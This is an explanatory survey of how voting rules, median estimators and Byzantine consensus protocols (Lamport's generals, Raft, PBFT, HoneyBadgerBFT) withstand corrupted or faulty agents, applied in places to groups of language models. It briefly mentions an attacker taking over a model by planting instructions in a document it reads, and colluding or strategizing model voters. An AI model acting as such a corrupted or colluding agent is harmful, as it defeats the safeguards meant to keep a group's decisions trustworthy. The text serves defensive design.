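Range voting is fragile, but its scores can show how much voters value each option, which rankings leave out. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which 50 voters value option *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, while another 50 value *b* at 100 and *a* at 0. The rankings are evenly split, so a rule that uses only rankings may elect *a*, even though its total value is one hundredth of *b*'s. Scores would reveal the difference, but only if the voters report them honestly.

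A fixed leader fails as soon as an attacker controls that one agent. Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, compares majority voting with all other rules, including a fixed leader, under which each of two options wins in half of all possible vote patterns. If the number of voters is odd and the attacker can change a given number of votes, no other such rule has fewer patterns in which the attacker can overturn the result. With 11 voters and one changed vote, the attacker can overturn 924 of the 2,048 patterns (45%) under majority voting and all of them under a leader. When the votes are coin flips and the faults are small and random, a leader's result is overturned less often than a majority's.

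Voting in stages also lowers the limit. Suppose 25 agents form five teams of five, each team votes, and the majority of teams decides. An attacker needs only nine agents, three in each of three teams, compared with 13 in a single vote of all 25. With 11 teams of 11, the attacker needs 36 of the 121 agents, and the share approaches one quarter as the number and size of the teams grow. Heilman estimates that small random errors are also about 5.7 times as likely to change the outcome in a two-stage vote with 51 equal "states" as in a single majority vote.

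### When the honest voters disagree

Each honest voter who makes a mistake reduces by one the number of votes an attacker must corrupt. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) gives a simple bound for Condorcet winners. If the winner's narrowest head-to-head lead is Δ votes, changing ⌊Δ/2⌋ + 1 ballots is enough to unseat it, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, if four of 11 honest voters choose wrongly, the correct option leads 7–4, and changing two ballots is enough to defeat it. If all 11 had chosen correctly, the attacker would have to change six.

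The table below applies this to 11 voters choosing between two options. The *f* corrupted voters always choose the wrong option, and each honest voter independently chooses the right one with the probability shown. The leader is picked at random from the 11 voters.

| Corrupted voters | Majority (honest accuracy 0.8) | Random leader (0.8) | Majority (0.6) | Random leader (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
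| 0 | 0.988 | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.727 | 0.633 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.655 | 0.483 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.315 | 0.436 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.509 | 0.159 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.262 | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.327 |

The right answer always needs six votes, so each additional corrupted voter leaves the honest voters less room for error. With three corrupted voters, six of the eight honest ones must be right. With five, all six honest voters must be right, which has probability 0.8⁶ = 0.262. The random leader's accuracy, 0.8(11 − *f*)/11, falls by 7.3 percentage points with each additional corrupted voter. Majority voting loses only 2.1 points to the first corrupted voter but 31.5 to the fifth.

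The random leader overtakes the vote at *f* = 5 when honest accuracy is 0.8, and already at *f* = 2 when it is 0.6. This is a poor argument for choosing leaders by lot, because in both cases the leader is by then right less than half the time and a coin toss would do better. The pattern is general in large groups. If honest voters are right with probability *p*, the right answer gets about *p*(*n* − *f*) votes and needs *n*/2, so majority voting works while

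*f*/*n* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

At the limit, a random leader's accuracy is one half. The formula gives a limit of 47% for *p* = 0.95, 37.5% for *p* = 0.8 and 17% for *p* = 0.6, so making the honest agents more accurate also makes the group harder to attack. At 80% accuracy, a leader known to be honest beats the vote once at least three voters are corrupted.

Plurality voting tolerates slightly more colluders when there are more options, provided honest errors are spread across the wrong answers. With *p* = 0.8 and a large group, it withstands up to 37.5% colluders with two options, and about 42% with four options if honest errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. If all the honest errors fall on the colluders' answer, the limit with four options is also 37.5%.

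Honest voters may also split their votes if they all rank the same *k* acceptable options above the rest but disagree about the order. Under plurality, the most popular acceptable option may then have only (*n* − *f*)/*k* votes, so the attacker can win once *f* exceeds *n*/(*k* + 1). Kondratev and Nesterov give an example with five candidates in which 57% of the voters prefer the same three to the other two. Plurality elects one of the other two with 22% of the vote. A runoff between the top two also elects one of them, while instant runoff elects one of the majority's three. A group of language models can split its vote in the same way if the counter treats "one half" and "0.5" as different answers.

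The next table converts Kondratev and Nesterov's thresholds for four options into the corrupted share that each rule withstands.

| Rule | One acceptable option | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Minimax | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Plurality | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Black's rule | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Borda | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
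| Veto | 0% | 0% | 75% |

From left to right in the table, plurality becomes weaker, Borda becomes stronger, and veto goes from useless to the best rule. When only one option is unacceptable, every honest voter vetoes it. To make that option win, the attacker has to spread its own vetoes over the other three, so it needs more than three times as many voters as the honest side. Veto is therefore a bad rule for finding the single right answer, but a good one for keeping a group away from one dangerous action that honest agents can recognise, even if most of the group is corrupted.

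Near-ties between options also weaken more elaborate rules, such as Kemeny's. Kemeny's rule chooses the overall ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of options, and it elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) finds the rule fragile when options are similar, because an attacker can easily move one option above its close competitors. The paper compares this to fake reviews on recommendation sites.

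A designer can't always calculate the safety margin of a particular set of ballots. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, note that finding the smallest number of votes that would change the winner is easy for Borda and Bucklin but NP-complete for Copeland and minimax, meaning that no efficient general method is known. With five agents and four options, a program can try every possibility, but the difficulty could matter in large networks.

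A group can also withstand far more corruption from a crude attack than its worst-case limit. Le Caillec and colleagues simulated 3,000 agents that ranked seven options and repeatedly averaged their information with neighbours, without a central counter. Between 1% and 45% of the agents held the true ranking in reverse, and the honest agents held noisy versions of it. Both Borda and Copeland withstood far more corruption than the theoretical minimum they had derived. Copeland broke at lower levels of corruption than Borda in the early rounds, but its rankings had smaller errors later. However, the corrupted agents followed the averaging procedure and, unlike a cleverer attacker, did not adapt their ballots to the honest ones.

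### Why no count of final answers survives a corrupted majority

None of the rules in the first table above withstands the corruption of more than half of the voters, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no other rule of the same type can. The proof covers rules, including randomized ones, that see only the agents' final answers. It assumes that the rule is anonymous, so it doesn't matter which agent gave which answer, and answer-symmetric, so swapping the names of two answers swaps their chances of winning.

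Suppose all honest agents give the right answer and all corrupted agents give the same wrong one. A rule is "mostly robust to minority corruption" if it picks the right answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half the agents are corrupted. It is "mostly robust to slight majority corruption" if it picks the right answer at least half the time when the corrupted agents have the smallest possible majority. By Proposition 1, no anonymous, answer-symmetric rule can be both.

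Suppose six of 11 agents answer A and five answer B. If A is right, the five are a corrupted minority, and the first requirement makes the rule pick A more than half the time. If B is right instead, the six are corrupted, but the rule receives the same answers, so it still picks A, the wrong answer, more than half the time. The symmetry assumptions prevent the rule from avoiding this by favouring particular agents or answers.

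The two chances of success therefore add up to at most 1. With 11 agents, majority voting is always right if five are corrupted and always wrong if six are. A leader drawn by lot is right with probability 6/11 if five are corrupted and 5/11 if six are. Randomness makes the failure more gradual, but any improvement over majority voting against a corrupted majority of six reduces the chance of success against a corrupted minority of five by at least as much.

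A rule can escape the barrier only by giving up one of the assumptions. Relying on a particular leader gives up anonymity, but a trustworthy leader can be right even if the other ten agents are corrupted. Setting a default option gives up the equal treatment of answers. If 11 agents vote on whether to delete a database and deletion requires nine votes, eight corrupted agents can't force it, but three can block a deletion that everyone else wants. A default makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other.

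Content-aware aggregation drops the last assumption, that the rule uses only final answers. *The Consensus Trap* proposes that agents take turns writing one shared line of reasoning, so that a minority can correct mistakes before the group reaches a final answer. It proves that this can work even when a majority of agents are corrupted, provided that the honest agents' corrections outweigh, on average, the damage that the corrupted agents do in their turns.

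### Means, medians and geometric medians

When agents estimate a number, one corrupted report can make the mean arbitrarily wrong, while the median withstands any corrupted minority. A trimmed mean withstands *k* corrupted reports by discarding the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the rest.

In the example below, nine agents would report the whole numbers from 96 to 104 if none were corrupted. Corruption starts with the agents that have the lowest estimates, and each corrupted agent reports 10,000 instead. The trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest reports.

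| Corrupted reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 2,301 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 3,401 | 2,082 | 103 |
| 4 | 4,501 | 4,062 | 104 |
| 5 | 5,601 | 6,041 | 10,000 |

Each corrupted report moves the median by just one position among the honest estimates, so the size of the shift depends on how close together those estimates are. If four agents report 10 and five report 100, changing a single report from 100 to 10 moves the median from 100 to 10. A single corrupted vote can similarly change the result of a close vote between two options.

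The median is also less precise than the mean when errors are independent and normally distributed. In a large group, its variance is about π/2, or 1.57, times that of the mean, so a group that uses the median needs about 57% more agents to be equally precise when none of them is faulty. A trimmed mean falls between the two, and is a reasonable choice if the designer can put a reliable upper limit on the number of faults.

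When an answer has several components, taking the median of each one separately can produce a result that nobody would accept. If three agents each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the reports, divides the budget equally in this case. With one component, it is the same as the ordinary median.

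A distant report cannot drag the geometric median far because each report in effect pulls on it with the same force, whatever its distance. Suppose a share *α* of the reports is corrupted, the honest reports all lie within a distance *r* of some centre, and the geometric median is at a distance *D* from that centre. For *D* greater than *r*, each honest report pulls it back towards the centre with a force of at least √(1 − *r*²/*D*²). Each corrupted report pulls it away with a force of at most 1. The forces can balance only if (1 − *α*)√(1 − *r*²/*D*²) is no greater than *α*, which gives

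*D* ≤ *r*(1 − *α*)/√(1 − 2*α*).

The bound is 1.06*r* for a corrupted share of 25%, 1.34*r* for 40% and 3.61*r* for 49%, and it becomes infinite at one half. As with the ordinary median, the guarantee is weak when the honest agents disagree widely, because *r* is then large.

### Voters who lie to get a better outcome

So far the corrupted voters have wanted the group to fail. An agent may instead misreport its preferences among the options to get an outcome it likes better. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by doing this.

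By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic voting rule under which at least three options can win is open to manipulation on some set of ballots, unless it is a dictatorship (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*). The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting for the less preferred option can never help the voter.

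*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) explains that a dictatorship is the exception because the dictator gets its favourite option by being honest and nobody else can affect the outcome. This removes only the incentive to lie, and a dictator with bad preferences can cause a bad outcome without lying. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for a single leader when the concern is faulty agents.

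Under Borda, an agent can sometimes change the winner just by ranking a strong rival last. Suppose three agents rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. With honest ballots, *a* wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the last two agents reports *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* instead, *a* drops to 11 points and *b* wins. Corrupted voters can cast the same kind of ballot, which is why Borda has a low limit against them.

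Some voting rules make it hard to compute which false ballot would benefit the voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a result by Bartholdi and Orlin that the single transferable vote (instant runoff when there is one winner) can resist manipulation in this way. The protection disappears when there are few options. Four options have only 24 possible rankings, so an agent that knows the other ballots can try them all. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' benchmark for language models uses this search to find every ballot that would benefit the voter.

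Numerical decisions offer a better way around the theorem. Suppose each agent has an ideal value and likes an outcome less the further it is from that value in either direction. If the rule takes the mean, agents can gain by exaggerating. For example, an agent whose ideal is 40 can report 0 to pull a mean of 50 downwards. Exaggerating doesn't help if the rule takes the median, because an agent whose ideal is below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which moves the outcome further from that ideal. The earlier case in which a voter gained by raising one grade doesn't contradict this, because that voter was comparing the medians of several candidates.

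*On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) characterises all the rules of this kind. A rule that uses only the reported ideals, treats the agents alike and never rewards lying must take the median of the reports and some fixed values set by the designer, who can choose them to make the rule more cautious. For example, if five agents propose a spending limit and the designer adds two fixed values of zero, the median of the seven numbers is the second-lowest proposal. An attacker would then need to control four agents to force the limit arbitrarily high, but only two to force it to zero.

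A single voter can rarely change the result of a large election, so coalitions matter more. *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) studies a broad family of rules that includes Borda, Copeland and instant runoff. When the other ballots are independent and favour no option, the threshold for a coalition to have the power to change the winner is around √*n* members, where *n* is the number of voters. As *n* grows, a coalition that grows more slowly than √*n*, such as *n*^0.4, almost never has this power, while one that grows faster, such as *n*^0.6, almost always does, even though its share of the voters shrinks towards zero.

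This is again because coin-flip votes are typically decided by a margin of about √*n*. With 10,000 coin-flip ballots and two options, a bloc of 300 extra voters makes its preferred option win about 99.9% of the time. If each of the 10,000 voters is right 55% of the time, the right answer leads by about 1,000 votes on average, give or take 100, and 300 extra votes for the wrong answer almost never change the result. A small coalition is dangerous mainly when the honest voters have no real information about the question.

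### Random faults on ballots

Ballots may also change by accident, for example when a model misreads the options or a message gets garbled. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, modelled a fault as a random swap of two neighbouring options on one ballot. They defined a rule's robustness as the lowest probability, across all possible sets of ballots, that the winner stays the same. If a rule's robustness is *ρ* for one fault, it is at least *ρ*^*k* for *k* faults.

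The table gives their bounds for ten options.

| Rule | Chance that the winner survives one random swap, worst case |
|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | 89% to 90% |
| Bucklin | at least 89% |
| Plurality with a runoff | at least 83% |
| Copeland, minimax | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 10% |

Procaccia and colleagues accordingly class the first three rows as robust and the last two as fragile. Plurality does well because only one of the nine possible swaps on a ballot, the one between first and second place, changes any option's score, whereas every swap changes Borda scores. The rules rank very differently under deliberate attacks, where Copeland and minimax withstand any corrupted minority when the honest voters agree, and a single corrupted voter can defeat veto.

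The low figures come from worst-case sets of ballots on which the options are exactly tied. In Borda's worst case, the voters rank the options in the same circular order but start at different points, so all the scores are equal and nearly any swap produces a new winner. Switching between tied options does little harm, so the 2007 ranking is a weak guide to ordinary use.

Borda does much better in simulations. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) started with random rankings and gave each ballot a fixed probability of being replaced by a new random one. The table shows how often this changed the winner with three options.

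| Rule | 1% of ballots replaced | 10% of ballots replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Borda is about as stable as plurality, and Copeland is the least stable. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable rule among those that treat the options evenly, give each voter little influence and never elect an option that loses head to head against every other. Plurality can elect such an option, as it did with the first set of ballots in this reference. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) modeled faults as random swaps, like the 2007 model, but used typical simulated elections instead of the worst ones. Borda winners generally survived more swaps than plurality winners.

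Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion by proof in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They were designing a system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which models of donors, recipients, volunteers and employees vote on where each donation should go. The models predict people's preferences imperfectly, so the researchers wanted a voting rule that would give the same result on the predictions as on the true preferences. They proved that if one option's average Borda score is sufficiently far ahead of another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters.

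No such guarantee holds for rules that follow pairwise majorities, such as Copeland and Kemeny. Kahng and colleagues give a counterexample, illustrated here with ten options. Suppose 55% of voters rank *x* first and *y* second, while 45% rank *y* first and *x* last, so a majority prefers *x* to *y*. If noise swaps *x* and *y* on a third of the first group's ballots, support for *x* over *y* falls to about 37%. Noise hardly ever reverses their order on the second group's ballots, because they are far apart there. Adding more voters makes the reversal of the majority more certain.

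Borda elects *y* with and without the noise, so it passes this test of stability. But if *x* is the right answer and the 45% are corrupted, Borda is wrong in both cases, while a pairwise rule is right until the noise is added. A designer has good reason to use Borda when expecting accidental errors in rankings, but not when expecting voters to collude, unless honest agents can also check whether the winner beats its rivals head to head.

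## Proofs about agreement with and without a leader

The limits in the last section assume that a trusted program counts the ballots. Without one, a faulty agent can send different votes to different agents, and the honest agents may then reach different decisions, as in the earlier example of a group of five.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) defined what a group needs to reach agreement when some agents are faulty. Each agent starts with a private value, such as a vote or a sensor reading. After exchanging messages, all honest agents must hold the same list of values, and the entry for each honest agent must be its real value. The entry for a faulty agent can be anything. The honest agents can then apply any voting rule to their lists and get identical results.

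Many groups of language models can avoid the problem because a single program passes all their messages. If the program posts each message to a transcript that every agent reads, no agent can send different messages to different agents. The limits from the last section then apply, as long as the program is reliable. The results below matter when agents message each other directly, for example because they belong to different organisations and have no program they all trust.

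### Why three agents are too few

Before Pease and colleagues' 1980 paper, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, according to a note accompanying the paper. Triple modular redundancy seems to support this, since two working modules outvote a broken one. But Lamport and colleagues point out that the working modules produce the same output only if they receive the same input, and a faulty sensor can send each of them a different one.

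Lamport and colleagues simplify the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent. Running the procedure once with each agent as commander gives all loyal agents the same list of orders, one from each agent.

Suppose there are two lieutenants and one traitor among the three generals. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

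- The commander is loyal and lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 then has to attack, because loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander.
- The commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is reporting honestly.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander orders it to retreat. In the second case, lieutenant 1 therefore attacks while lieutenant 2 retreats, even though both are loyal. Further discussion can't help, because the traitor can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that the problem remains even with unlimited rounds of messages.

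Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three reports it holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two correct reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders accurately, so they hold the same three reports. If those reports are all different, the lieutenants follow a default they agreed on beforehand, so they still reach the same decision.

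In general, *n* agents can tolerate *f* Byzantine faults with unsigned messages only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Lamport and colleagues show that 3*f* agents are too few to tolerate *f* traitors by imagining three generals who each simulate up to *f* of the agents. If the larger group could cope with *f* traitors, the three generals could use its method to cope with one, which is impossible. The earlier group of five would have needed at least seven members to tolerate its two equivocating agents. Lamport and colleagues also prove that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

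Tolerating more traitors also takes more rounds, because the lieutenants have to check each other's reports about reports. The table gives the number of reports in Lamport and colleagues' procedure when every general's value has to reach all the others. Agents can bundle several reports into one message, but they still have to send every report.

| Traitors | Generals | Rounds | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
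| 1 | 4 | 2 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 36,090 |

### Signatures and deadlines

The three generals fail because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Digital signatures prevent this. If the commander signs each order and the lieutenants forward the signed copies to each other, both lieutenants will see when the commander has sent conflicting orders. They can then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that a signed version of their procedure works for any number of traitors *f*, although it still takes *f* + 1 rounds.

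The note on the 1980 paper gives a stricter requirement of 2*f* + 1 agents with signatures, presumably because the agents then take a majority vote. Signatures can give every honest agent the same list of votes however many agents are faulty, but if most of those votes are corrupt, the result will be too. Signatures also don't stop an agent from lying about its own opinion. If an attacker takes over a language model by planting instructions in a document it reads, the software around the model will still sign its false answers.

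All these procedures assume that agents can recognise when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on how long messages take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash. This holds even if no agent lies and the network eventually delivers every message.

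A situation is "open" if the group could still decide either yes or no. The proof first shows that some set of starting votes is open. Changing one agent's vote at a time can turn a set that leads to no into a set that leads to yes, so at some step a single agent's vote changes the outcome. But if that agent crashes before sending anything, the others can't know how it would have voted, so they must reach the same decision either way. At least one of the two sets that differ only in that agent's vote must therefore be open.

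The second part shows that an unlucky sequence of delays can keep the group undecided forever, even if every message eventually arrives. For any waiting message, some order of delivery lets it arrive and still leaves the outcome open. Otherwise, there would be a point where the outcome depended only on what one agent received next. If that agent then fell silent, the others would have to decide without it, since it might have crashed, but they could not tell which outcome it had already settled.

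The theorem shows only that endless delay is possible, not that it is likely. Fischer and colleagues suggest either making realistic assumptions about timing or accepting a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. They also describe a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of agents are working at the start and none crashes later, so the difficulty comes from agents that may fail partway through.

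*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks between the two extremes. Either message delays have a limit that nobody knows, or the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment. The second version describes the internet fairly well, since it usually delivers messages promptly but not always. The table shows the smallest group that can tolerate *f* faults when the agents run at predictable speeds.

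| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Unknown or eventual limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any size | 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any size | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |

The number of agents needed to tolerate *f* crashes rises to 2*f* + 1 because slow agents look like crashed ones. If 2*f* agents had to keep working after *f* crashes, a network failure that split them in half could lead each half to assume the other had crashed and make its own decision. Requiring a majority prevents this. Signatures no longer reduce the number of agents needed to tolerate Byzantine faults, because they can't show whether a silent agent is faulty or just slow.

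### Leaders that crash and leaders that lie

Most practical protocols use a leader because it is efficient for one server to propose and the others to respond. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which keeps identical copies of a list of commands on several servers. The leader accepts requests, adds them to its list and sends them to the other servers, called followers. A command is final once a majority of servers have stored it.

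The leader also sends regular heartbeat signals to show that it is still running. As the lecture slides *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016) explain, a follower that stops receiving them stands for election and becomes leader if a majority votes for it. Elections divide time into numbered terms with at most one leader each, so servers can recognise and reject messages from an old leader that has come back. Raft tolerates *f* crashes with 2*f* + 1 servers. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one of the servers that elect a new leader has every final command. Servers also don't vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than their own.

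Raft doesn't protect against a leader that sends false messages. Followers copy what the leader sends without checking with each other, so a Byzantine leader can give two followers one command and two others a different one, then tell each follower that its command is final. An overlap of one server between two majorities also doesn't ensure agreement if that server may send false messages.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a protocol, usually known as PBFT, that tolerates *f* Byzantine servers out of 3*f* + 1. It also has a leader, but the other servers check each proposal with one another before acting on it. A quorum consists of 2*f* + 1 servers, or three out of four when *f* is 1. A request goes through the following steps:

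1. A client sends a request. The leader gives it the next number in the sequence and sends this proposal to the other servers.
2. Each of the other servers checks that it hasn't already accepted a different request with that number from the same leader. If not, it announces its acceptance to everyone. A server that has the proposal and 2*f* matching announcements from others knows that a quorum supports it.
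3. Each server that has this proof announces that it does. After collecting 2*f* + 1 such announcements, a server carries out the request, once it has finished all those with lower numbers.
4. The client accepts a result when *f* + 1 servers have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

The first vote prevents a leader from getting two different requests approved under the same number. Each request would need a quorum, and any two quorums have at least

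2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

servers in common. At most *f* of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest server never accepts both requests. With four servers, two groups of three always share at least two servers, only one of which can be faulty.

The second vote protects the decision if the leader changes. After the first vote, only one server may know that a quorum supports the request. If that server acted immediately, a new leader might consult only the other servers and give the same number to a different request. After the second vote, at least *f* + 1 honest servers have proof of that support, and every quorum includes at least one of them.

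In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov (2002) use the overlap between sets of responding servers to explain why 3*f* servers are too few to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Because *f* servers may never respond, a service has to act after hearing from *n* − *f* of its *n* servers. Two sets of that size may have only *n* − 2*f* members in common. If the silent servers were honest but slow, up to *f* of the common members may be faulty, which leaves *n* − 3*f* honest ones. This number has to be at least 1, so the service needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers.

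| Faults tolerated | Servers (and votes needed) with Raft | Servers (and votes needed) with PBFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (2) | 4 (3) |
| 2 | 5 (3) | 7 (5) |
| 3 | 7 (4) | 10 (7) |

Intermediate numbers bring no benefit under PBFT. Six servers tolerate only one Byzantine fault, the same as four, and they exchange more messages.

### Replacing a leader

A PBFT leader cannot push a proposal through alone, because every request needs a quorum. It could still block every request by proposing nothing, so the other servers need a way to remove it. Each server starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the server can carry out the request, it stops cooperating with the leader and calls for the next one. The role passes through the servers in a fixed order, so there can be at most *f* faulty leaders in a row.

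The new leader needs calls for replacement from a quorum, including its own. Each call comes with proof of the requests that its sender knows passed the first vote. The new leader must propose these requests again under their old numbers, and the other servers repeat its calculation to check that it left nothing out. A faulty server cannot remove a good leader by itself, because honest servers join a call for replacement early only after *f* + 1 servers have made one.

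The timer has to be long enough that servers don't mistake a slow leader for a faulty one. Castro and Liskov's protocol doubles the waiting time after each failed replacement, so that it eventually exceeds the real delay. If the first two replacement leaders are also faulty and the initial limit is one minute, the group waits one minute for the first and two for the second. Replacing leaders can also cause failures, as in the 2020 Cloudflare outage, when a network fault kept triggering Raft elections.

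A faulty leader can choose the order of requests. This is harmless if the requests are unrelated, but if two agents both ask for the last unit of a resource, the leader decides which one gets it. The other servers check that they all have the same order, but PBFT has no rule about which order is fair.

A faulty leader can also work as slowly as the timer allows. If the limit is five seconds, it can take 4.9 seconds to complete the request that the others are timing, then do the same each time the timer restarts, so no server ever has grounds to replace it. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Prime* that such systems are "correct" in the traditional sense but of limited use under attack, because faulty servers can make progress extremely slow.

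Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) found in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* that a single faulty client or server could make PBFT and three later protocols "virtually unusable". The table shows the operations per second they measured, as reported in their slides, *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*.

| Protocol | No faults | Faulty client | Faulty leader | Other faulty server |
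|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | not applicable | 19,000 |
| HQ | 15,000 | not applicable | not applicable | system crashed |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | system crashed | 0 |

A faulty leader thus reduced PBFT's speed by more than 98%, and a faulty follower did even more damage. Castro and Liskov had reported in 1999 that a file service using PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one, but they measured it without faults, using software that could not yet replace a leader. Some of the failures in the table may be due more to flaws in particular programs than to limits of the protocols. Even so, the proofs guarantee only that the servers never contradict each other and eventually respond, and a system can do both and still be too slow to use.

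Much of this loss is avoidable. Aardvark, a protocol that Clement and colleagues designed in response, handled between 11,706 and 38,667 requests per second under a broad range of faults. Its top speed was lower than that of the best existing protocol in their tests, but within 40% of it. The protection seems worth the lower top speed for any group that expects hostile members.

### Protocols without a leader

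Leaderless protocols avoid the delays of replacing a leader by letting every server propose at once. A well-known example is HoneyBadgerBFT, which Andrew Miller and colleagues published in 2016. Each server broadcasts a batch of requests, with two rounds of cross-checking to ensure that all honest servers receive the same batch. The servers then vote yes or no on including each batch, and at least *n* − *f* batches are included. Like PBFT, HoneyBadgerBFT needs 3*f* + 1 servers. It doesn't depend on time limits because the votes use shared random coin flips, the second solution that Fischer and colleagues suggested.

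HoneyBadgerBFT requires more messages than PBFT. In PBFT, the leader sends *n* − 1 proposals, the other servers send (*n* − 1)² announcements in the first vote, and all the servers send *n*(*n* − 1) in the second, for a total of 2*n*(*n* − 1). Each broadcast in HoneyBadgerBFT takes slightly more, (*n* − 1)(2*n* + 1), and there are *n* broadcasts. The table leaves out the yes-or-no votes, which add more messages.

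| Servers | PBFT, one proposal | HoneyBadgerBFT, broadcasts from all servers | HoneyBadgerBFT, per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 108 | 27 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,890 | 189 |
| 31 | 1,860 | 58,590 | 1,890 |

Protocols with and without a leader need nearly the same amount of communication per proposal, so a leaderless protocol can be efficient when there are many requests to process. It is wasteful when a group needs only one decision and one good proposal would be enough. For language models, the number of messages probably matters less than the amount of text they generate. A leader can write one answer for the others to check, whereas every proposer in a leaderless design has to write its own.

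The extra answers are useful if the group wants to choose the best one. In DecentLLMs, all the workers send their answers to the evaluators in a single round, so a faulty worker can't hold up the others, and the evaluators compare mediocre answers with better ones. But Jo and Park assume that message delays have a known limit and that most workers and most evaluators are honest. DecentLLMs therefore avoids the problems of a faulty leader but doesn't tolerate unpredictable networks as well as HoneyBadgerBFT does.

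### Agreeing on a wrong answer

All these protocols guarantee agreement, but a group can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a sensor produces a meaningless reading, their procedure can only ensure that every processor uses that same reading. They recommend having several sensors as well as several processors.

PBFT turns agreement into correct results by requiring the servers to be deterministic. They start in the same state and run code that always produces the same output from the same input, so once they agree on the order of requests, all honest servers compute the same results. The leader decides when a request runs but does not determine its result. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and two correct answers may use different words, so a client waiting for *f* + 1 identical replies might never get them.

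Castro and Liskov faced a small version of this problem. The file system records when a file changes, but the servers' clocks differ slightly. If the leader chooses the time, the votes ensure that every server records the same one, but a faulty leader can send everybody the same wrong value, so the servers need a fixed test for whether a value is acceptable. Alternatively, the leader collects signed values from 2*f* + 1 servers, and everyone uses the median. At most *f* of these values come from faulty servers, so the median always lies within the range of the honest ones, whichever servers the leader picks.

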